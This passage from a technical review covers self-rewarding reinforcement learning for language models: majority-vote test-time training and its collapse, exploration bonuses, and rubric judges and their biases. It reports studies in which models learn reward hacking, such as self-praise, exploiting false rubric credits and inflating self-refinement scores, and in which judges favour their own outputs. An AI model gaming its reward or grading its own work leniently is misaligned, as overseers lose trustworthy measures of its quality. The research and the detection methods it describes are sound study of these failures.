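Self-certainty did much worse in *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026). When the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with it, the average response shrank from about 990 tokens to 100 by step 60, and accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K eventually fell to zero. With a vote-based reward, the same model reached 75.0% on GSM8K by step 60, but its accuracy dropped from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. The two teams used different models, and Joarder and colleagues set the learning rate three times as high. Such details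 may affect which reward is safest more than the reward formulas do.

### Why training on wrong answers can help

TTRL can raise a model's accuracy with one response above its original accuracy with voting. He et al. report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when it voted over 1,024 responses. After TTRL on those problems, it scored 68.1% with a single response. If training had only made the model more likely to give its original majority answer to each problem, the second score could not have exceeded the first, so training on some problems must have changed the answers to others.

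The researchers tested this by training on six problems, one at a time, for which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each time, they tracked two other problems not used in training, and the model went from wrong to right on both. However, these were the same two problems on which the model had improved in the 25-problem experiment, and its most confident responses to them were already mostly right. The model only needed to become more decisive, which it could learn from a problem it got wrong.

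A larger test used 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy on two competition sets still improved. He et al. interpret this as evidence that sharpening carries over to problems where the model's confident answers are more often correct. Learning to present answers in the expected format may also contribute, as it did for Self-Instruct. Some base models also seem to improve under almost any reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites earlier work in which even random rewards helped. An early gain is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good.

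### Why more problems make collapse more likely

Those 32 wrongly labelled problems did not cause a collapse, perhaps because there were so few. He and colleagues trained the same model on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable on sets of 32 and 128 but led to reward hacking on sets of 512 or more. In three repeats with different random seeds, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did. Repetition cannot be the cause, because the 32-problem run went over each problem about 600 times and the 512-problem run about 38 times.

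He et al. propose that the model memorises a few isolated answers when the training set is small, but has to change more generally when it is large. Consistent with this, the model trained on 512 problems ended up about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. If they are right, TTRL should be relatively safe on a small test set, and majority-vote training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 did improve accuracy without a collapse.

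Ding offers a mathematical explanation. Consider N problems with two possible answers each, where the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Each problem has its own parameter uᵢ, and all the problems share v, which could be a general leaning towards one number or format. λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. Suppose the model initially favours one answer on half the problems and the other answer on the rest. Each problem supplies 1/N of the training signal, so with many problems each uᵢ moves slowly towards its own majority, while v receives the signal from all of them. If chance tips v slightly towards one answer, the vote on every undecided problem shifts slightly that way, and training on those votes tips v further. This feedback grows at a rate that does not depend on N, so with more problems it has longer to grow before the individual problems settle.

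The two processes are in a race, and the shared one wins once the number of problems exceeds roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random tilt and a is the model's initial confidence. F(a) is the average push towards a problem's current favourite, and F* is its value at the point where problems stop amplifying the tilt. With three responses per vote, that happens when the favoured answer reaches a probability of about 79%. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in when λ²N · ln[F*/F(a)] passed about 2.6. If λ is 0.1, that means about 500 problems for a model that initially gives its favoured answers 62% of the time, and about 4,500 for one that gives them 73% of the time. Nobody has measured λ for a real language model in this way, so these numbers only illustrate how much initial confidence matters.

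In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Predicting which runs will collapse is harder. Ding's predictions, based on measurements from the start of training, ranked the runs by risk but were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

### Collapse as a test of the starting model

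He and colleagues also measured how long models can train on majority votes before they collapse. They define the Model Collapse Step as the point at which the rewards agree with the true ones less than 1% of the time. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The collapse test needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs, so it could be a way to choose a base model with less compute.

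Three of the seven models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation comes from the difference between these two groups. The measure as defined also requires correct answers, although the researchers describe it as needing none, because detecting the collapse step means comparing the rewards with the true ones. Only the training works without correct answers. A lab that lacks them would have to look for another sign of collapse, such as an abrupt change in response length.

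### Making the signal harder to game

A natural remedy is to stop the current model from setting its own labels. Co-rewarding, by Zhang and colleagues, does this in two ways. In the first version, another model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The model in training answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. Answers that depend on the exact wording then earn less, but an error that survives rephrasing still earns full reward, so a model that always answers 0 would too.

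In the second version, a slowly changing copy of the model acts as a teacher, and its majority answer becomes the label:

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · current model

The weight α starts at about 0.99 and rises towards 1, so the teacher at first moves about 1% of the way to the current model at each step, and by the end it hardly moves. If the current model suddenly starts to answer 0, the teacher's vote will not immediately change to 0.

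The table shows accuracy after training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 maths problems.

| Training signal | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.2% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 9.2% |
| Co-rewarding, rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 10.6% |
| Co-rewarding, slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 14.3% |
| Correct answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 20.6% |

Rephrasing prevented collapse on a smaller training set but not on this one, while the slow teacher remained stable on both. The slow teacher's labels became more accurate during training, whereas the accuracy of labels from ordinary majority voting fell almost to zero. The training curves cover only about 300 steps, so it is unclear whether a slow teacher prevents collapse or postpones it.

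The GSM8K results make the label-free methods look better than they are. A model that solves 71% of competition problems should not fail three-quarters of school problems, so much of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from learning to finish and format an answer. On the two harder sets, training on correct answers still clearly outperformed the label-free methods.

Another approach is to combine rewards that fail in opposite ways. Joarder and colleagues scored each response on the share of other responses that agreed with it and on self-certainty, put both scores on a common scale, and averaged them. This kept Qwen2.5-1.5B stable for longer than either reward alone, but its GSM8K accuracy still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. They then added a penalty on the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of variety. The model then kept 88.9% of its peak GSM8K accuracy at step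 340, compared with 97.7% when trained on correct answers. Each result comes from a single run.

Lin and colleagues try to intervene before the correct answer disappears. Their system, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often the majority answer to each problem changes. When the majority answer changes often and then suddenly settles, this indicates that one answer has just displaced the others, which a program can detect without knowing which answer is right. The system reduces the reward while the vote is unstable, gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips problems whose majority answer has settled after frequent changes. Compared with plain TTRL, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama. It also reduced the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2%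 to 28.0%. The reward for minority answers doesn't depend on whether they are right, so it helps preserve competing answers without favouring the correct one.

### How much exploration is enough

Many proposed fixes add an exploration term to the training objective, which keeps the model's answers varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong this term must be. For a single problem, it finds two thresholds. Below the lower one, the model always ends up concentrated on one answer, and above the upper one, it always ends up spread across answers. Between them, the outcome depends on where the model starts. In the simplest case, an answer's reward is the chance that another response agrees with it, and exploration pulls the model towards giving all n answers equally often. The thresholds are then 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.10 and about 0.28 for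 ten answers. Preventing a collapse can therefore take much less exploration than reversing one.

A more practical form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. Suppose the model writes G responses and an answer appears k times. Each response with that answer earns an extra c · log(G/k), where c is the strength of the bonus. Close to collapse, a typical group with any disagreement has G − 1 matching responses and one that differs. The matching ones earn 1 + c · log(G/(G − 1)), and the odd one out earns c · log G. Training favours the odd one out if its total is larger, which requires

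c > 1 / log(G − 1)

For groups of eight, the threshold is about 0.51.

That number can triple depending on when the training code adds the bonus, a detail that is easy to overlook. Group relative policy optimisation usually divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation. With seven votes against one, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division increases the gap between the rewards for winning and losing the vote from 1 to about 3. A bonus added before the division grows by the same factor, but one added afterwards does not, so it needs a strength of about 1.55 to undo a collapse or about 1.38 to prevent one.

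Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. They counted collapses only among problems where the answers were not already close to unanimous. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of these had collapsed to one answer after 200 steps. A bonus of 0.6 added before the division kept the share below 2% in all six runs. The same bonus added after the division had almost no effect, and 62% to 77% collapsed.

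Preventing collapse does not ensure that the correct answer becomes the most likely one. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40% and the correct one at 30%, and both the reward and the bonus treat all answers alike. To take the lead, the correct answer would first have to become as likely as the wrong one, but training would then treat the two identically and keep them equal. Hwang and Hwang prove this for average updates on one problem in isolation. Sharing parameters between problems can break the symmetry, and in one of their experiments it changed which answer was leading, but it does not systematically favour correct answers. Reliably promoting a correct minority answer requires a signal that depends on correctness, such as a verifier's decision.

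Exploration can keep the correct answer among a model's responses, so that a separate method can select it. With the bonus, at least one of 32 responses was correct on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% for plain TTRL. However, accuracy with a single response was lower with the bonus, at 36.5% compared with 48.1%. When the researchers used a separate reward model to pick the best of 32 responses, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% when the responses came from the untrained model.

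## Scoring one's own work against rubrics and critiques

Voting cannot score explanations, essays or medical advice, because two such responses almost never match exactly. A language model can instead judge each response, and training uses that judgment as the reward.

### From a rubric to a reward

A single overall mark hides the reasons behind it. Many developers therefore give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that usually applies to one particular prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out how the judge's verdicts become a reward. For each criterion k, the verdict gₖ is 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if not. The reward is then

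R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

where Σ₊ runs over criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. Negative weights mark things a response should avoid, and it earns those points by avoiding them. R always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the calendar agent has to explain the 1900 bug to the user who reported it, and writes four explanations.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
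|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that 1900 was not a leap year | 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the full rule for century years | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Says which dates were wrong | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes a false statement about the calendar | −2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average score is 0.6, so group relative policy optimisation makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. Preference training could use the same scores to pair A, as the preferred answer, with C or D. The scores also depend on the criteria's weights, and A and B would tie if all four criteria counted equally.

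According to explanation D, century years are never leap years, which is false, since 2000 was one. Suppose the judge credits D with the full rule because it mentions century years. D's reward rises to 0.7 and the average to 0.675, so this one wrong verdict causes training to make D slightly more likely instead of less likely.

### From written principles to rubric training

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, replaced part of the human feedback in training with a model's own judgements. People wrote a list of general principles, which the model used to critique and compare answers. Ren and colleagues describe how these comparisons trained a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

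Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) does not use a separate preference model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round, so its judging can improve along with its writing. Theoretical guarantees for such loops depend on how well the model judges at the start. In Meta-Rewarding, the model also evaluates its own judgements, and both the answers and the judgements yield preference pairs. Both methods raised win rates on AlpacaEval, but that benchmark uses another language model to compare answers, which is weaker evidence of improvement than comparisons by people would be.

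In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly replaced general principles with a separate rubric for each prompt, especially in medicine, science and instruction following. Language models often write these rubrics because hiring experts to do so is expensive. The judge is often a separate model too, and a cheap one because it has to grade every response at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, only for periodic checks.

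Using a separate judge makes this less purely self-evaluation, but the judge's weaknesses also matter for models that grade themselves. A model grading its own work can misread a rubric just as easily, and it also has the same mistaken beliefs as when it wrote the work. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which gains on self-graded rubrics did not always hold up under stronger judges.

### Critique and revision

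A score measures how well a model did but doesn't show what to change. Reflection, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, can also supply training data. The model can be trained to imitate the revised answer or to prefer it to the original. A typical revision prompt, used in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), contains the question, the previous attempt and the critique, with instructions to fix any errors identified in the critique and otherwise keep the original reasoning.

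Both ways of training assume that the revision is usually better. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then revises its answers, fixing 20% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones. It gains 6 correct answers and loses 7, so accuracy falls to 69%. If each revision is treated as better than the original, 7 of the 13 preference pairs in which correctness changed would teach the model to prefer the wrong answer. Revision raises accuracy only if the rate of fixing wrong answers divided by the rate of spoiling right ones is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy. This gets harder as models improve. A model that is right 90% of the time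 has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models did not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. *AhaPro* (2026), in its review of earlier work, adds that the models sometimes changed correct answers. The review also reports that models correct themselves better when told where the error is, which suggests that finding errors is a large part of the difficulty. It also describes SCoRe, a 2025 method that uses multi-turn reinforcement learning to train self-correction directly.

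Newer reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested self-correction in small language models, some of them trained for reasoning, and found that beyond some point, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. The length may not have caused the errors, because harder questions could lead to both. The study tested only small models, so it doesn't show how well the largest reasoning models correct themselves.

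Repeated revision can also raise the scores a model gives its own work without improving the work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan and colleagues, 2024), one model wrote essays under one prompt and graded them under another, then revised them using its own feedback. Its scores diverged from those of human graders who applied the same criteria, even though the experiment involved no training.

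More recent work on code found a similar pattern, although the scores came from running programs rather than from a model's opinion. An early version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that repeatedly optimised code. The measured score rose without a gain on the real task in 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, which covers code for graphics processors, and in 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design.

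### Why training finds a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for a response y to a prompt x as

J(x, y) = r(x, y) + B(y) + ε

where r is the true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is noise. Noise favours one response this time and another the next, so over many training steps it mostly averages out. A bias is attached to some feature of the text, such as length or a confident tone, and the model can learn to reproduce that feature on every prompt.

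The formula for the best policy under majority voting also applies here because it holds for any reward. If two responses are equally good but one contains a phrase that the judge overrates by 0.5, a full update multiplies that response's odds against the other by e^(0.5/β). With β = 1, this factor is about 1.65 after one round and about 148 after ten, if each round starts from the last. Training rewards real quality in the same way, but better answers may require knowledge the model lacks, whereas it can always add a sentence that praises its answer. Once the easy improvements in quality run out, exploiting the judge's bias is therefore the easiest way left to raise the score.

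A real judge has many biases mixed together, and nobody can observe r directly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a bias of their own. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer, and a fixed output format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus in turn on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench, a dataset of medical conversations. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

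Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table shows when it began and how the trained models then scored on a benchmark for the same kind of task (IFBench for models trained on VerInstruct). For comparison, the original model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised these to 33.3 and 47.4.

| Dataset | Bonus for | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
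|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and in poor responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Features with higher ratios tended to take over sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers they appeared in. Self-praise started late but did the most harm on both datasets. On HealthBench, the other two bonuses reduced the benefit of training, but the model still ended slightly better than it began.

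A benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers can miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the same preferences the model had learned to exploit.

The team's detection agent found the hacking by comparing early and late responses in the training logs. Its best version, which had no access to how the reward was built, placed the start of hacking within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. Each case involved a single, deliberately added bias, so detection should be harder when a judge has several subtle ones.

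### Do models favour their own answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between two summaries at a time. If two unbiased models each compare their own summary with the other's, the probabilities they give to their own should add up to 1, whichever summary is better. The total was above 1 for each pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries.

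The researchers suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could already identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and when GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were fine-tuned to recognise theirs better, their self-preference rose along with their accuracy. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also preferred summaries labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The link is suggestive, but models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as judging length, showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

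Self-preference has persisted in much newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Every model placed its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Removing the rubric barely changed the average, and showing the authors' names reduced it slightly. The models therefore seem to respond to something in the text rather than to the author's name.

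A model can appear to favour its own answers by rank but not by score. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it scores all models harshly. The researchers have not finished comparing the models' judgements with doctors', so some models may have judged their own answers correctly while the other seven judges were wrong.

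Criteria that a program can check avoid this uncertainty. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned the unit tests for 177 programming problems into rubric criteria and had twelve models judge which tests each program would pass. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failing code with how often it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated models. Eight of the twelve were significantly more lenient towards their own code. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, agreeing with the real tests 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own. A vote among judges from five model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on another benchmark.

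*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a judge's apparent bias toward its own wrong answers may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. A question that a model gets wrong is probably hard for it, so it may fail to recognise any wrong answer to that question. The team tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher probability. For Gemma 2 9B on open-ended questions, about half of the apparent bias remained after the correction. The team also repeated four earlier experiments, and about half of the results stayed statistically significant.

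Which explanation is right may not matter much for a model that trains on its own judgements. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better, and that harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge itself got wrong. Those are the questions where the model most needs correction. The same study found that longer reasoning before the verdict helped, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this, and Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from more reasoning effort on an instruction-following test.

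The harm self-preference does in training also depends on which answers the judge compares. If a judge adds the same bonus to everything it wrote, the bonus cancels out when all the answers in a group are its own, but not when some are someone else's. The bonus also doesn't cancel if it varies with how typical of the model an answer is, and Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges overrated text they found predictable. Training on a judge with this bias would sharpen the model much as the confidence rewards do.

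### Credit for criteria that were not met

A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it, or because it leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the results.

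To find misapplied criteria, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, a majority of the panel had found false credits in only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts. These figures have different denominators, but they suggest that training shifted the model towards responses that the judge wrongly credited. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

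The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, the medical model reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same exploitation.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In some, the response met only part of a criterion, as when explanation D gave half of the leap-year rule. In others, the judge inferred a claim the response never made. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

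Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They sampled responses from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The gap tracked the panel's scores closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. Because the gap measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, it is unlikely to help when the rubric itself is flawed.

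### Winning on the rubric and losing overall

The panel of three judges preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B over the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

The judges who did not have the rubric rated five qualities on a seven-point scale. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

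About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% went to errors and other things it should avoid. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than to foresee all the ways an answer can go wrong. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on the other criteria got slightly worse. Mahmoud and colleagues think the uneven weighting probably explains this difference, but they have not proven it, since they did not train on rebalanced rubrics.

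A better judge reduced the damage. In science, overall quality judged without the rubric fell by 1.65 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but by only 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

The panel could itself be wrong. Its members' agreement with human graders on individual criteria ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which balances missed and false credits. Human graders agree with one another about as well, but these scores still leave plenty of room for error. The panel may also make some of the same mistakes as the judges it was checking, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. One reason to believe the panel's verdict against the longer answers is that language models usually favour length. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated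 with a rank 1.31 places better.

### Dropping criteria and repairing rubrics

Yang, Guo and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In medicine, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. They point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge could not explain the fall, because it would shift all the scores equally. A bias that grew as the model's style changed could explain it, so they also checked the responses. Late in training, many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

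Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the responses to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If each criterion has a chance f of being dropped, the average advantage of a response only shrinks by a constant factor, which the training method removes anyway. What changes is the variance:

Var = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

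where δₖ is the verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. Suppose one response owes a lead of 4 points to a single criterion and another owes the same lead to four criteria worth 1 point each. With f = 0.5, the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Tricks that satisfy one criterion therefore earn a less reliable reward than answers that are better all round. The researchers offer this as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

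The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks that were not part of training.

| | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slows the decline. The best checkpoints without it are nearly as good, and in science the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. An engineer with access to the stronger judge would do better to stop at the peak, since the science model trained without dropout peaked 10 points above the later dropout average. Dropout is more useful to someone who cannot tell when the peak has passed. It also takes almost no effort to add, although it made no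 difference to the smallest model in medicine at this setting.

Some rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria all require clear organisation, dropping half the criteria at random removes all three only about one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together removes all three half the time, and this method improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at every model size. Another published method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

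Dropout doesn't add criteria that the rubric is missing. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find these omissions before training begins. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, such as an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response fails at least one of the revised criteria and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

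The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out a bad response, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little without an example to test the criticism on.

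Training three small models on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubrics, though often by a small margin. For Qwen3-4B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the next best rubrics and 40.0% before training. The improvements remained when the benchmarks controlled for length and style, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track a stronger judge's scores during training, so it is unclear whether repair prevents the late decline that dropout only slows. Repair also relies on a language model to identify which defects are real, and any mistake it makes becomes part of the rubric.

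## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

A judge's errors matter less when judging is much easier than doing the work. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a search, while checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The strongest argument for self-evaluation is that if a language model can recognise a good answer more often than it can write one, its judgements contain information that its answers lack, and training on them could improve it. The argument fails if the model misjudges answers to the same problems it gets wrong.

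### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage by how much filtering improves a model's output. Let f be the model that writes the answers, g the model that checks them, and J(f) the average quality of f's answers. The checker's scores reweight these answers, as a filter reweights training data, and f_w is the result. In the simplest case, f_w is what remains after discarding every answer that scores below some threshold. The generation-verification gap is

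gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

When the same model produces and checks the answers, the generation-verification gap is how much the model could improve its answers by using its own checks. The gap is measured before any training because fine-tuning can raise scores for unrelated reasons. In tests on school maths problems, two models improved by more than their gap after one round of training because they had also learned to put the answer in the required format.

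For answers that are either right or wrong, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give a simpler formula. If a model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the gain is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share that were right to begin with:

gain = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·u) − a

Here a is the solve rate, t is the share of right answers the checker accepts, and u is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The table gives the result for a model that solves a problem in 40 of 100 attempts.

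| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the solver's | 36 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 80% | 40 points |
| Shares most of the solver's mistakes | 36 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 44% | 4 points |
| Shares all of the solver's mistakes | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 40% | None |

The last row could describe the calendar agent grading its own patches. Its checks might even do harm, because it may reject correct dates that contradict its leap-year rule. No checker can help if the model never produces a right answer.

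### When models check themselves

Lu and colleagues measured these gains for 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from a different family check them. Among models checking their own answers or those of closely related models, the better problem-solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer. Across pairs of different models, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

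Shared mistakes are one explanation. Another may be that some models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model would mostly repeat the first and add little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for two older families.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own responses. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily when they were made by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. A strong model's errors may therefore be hard to catch partly because they are subtle. This agrees with *Mind the Gap*, where the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger.

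### Which tasks have a gap

For factual questions, Song, Zhang and colleagues found almost no gap between producing an answer and checking it. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers raised that by less than one percentage point. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

Sudoku should be easier to check than to solve, since checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated numbers. On small four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. But the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing, which suggests that a task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check.

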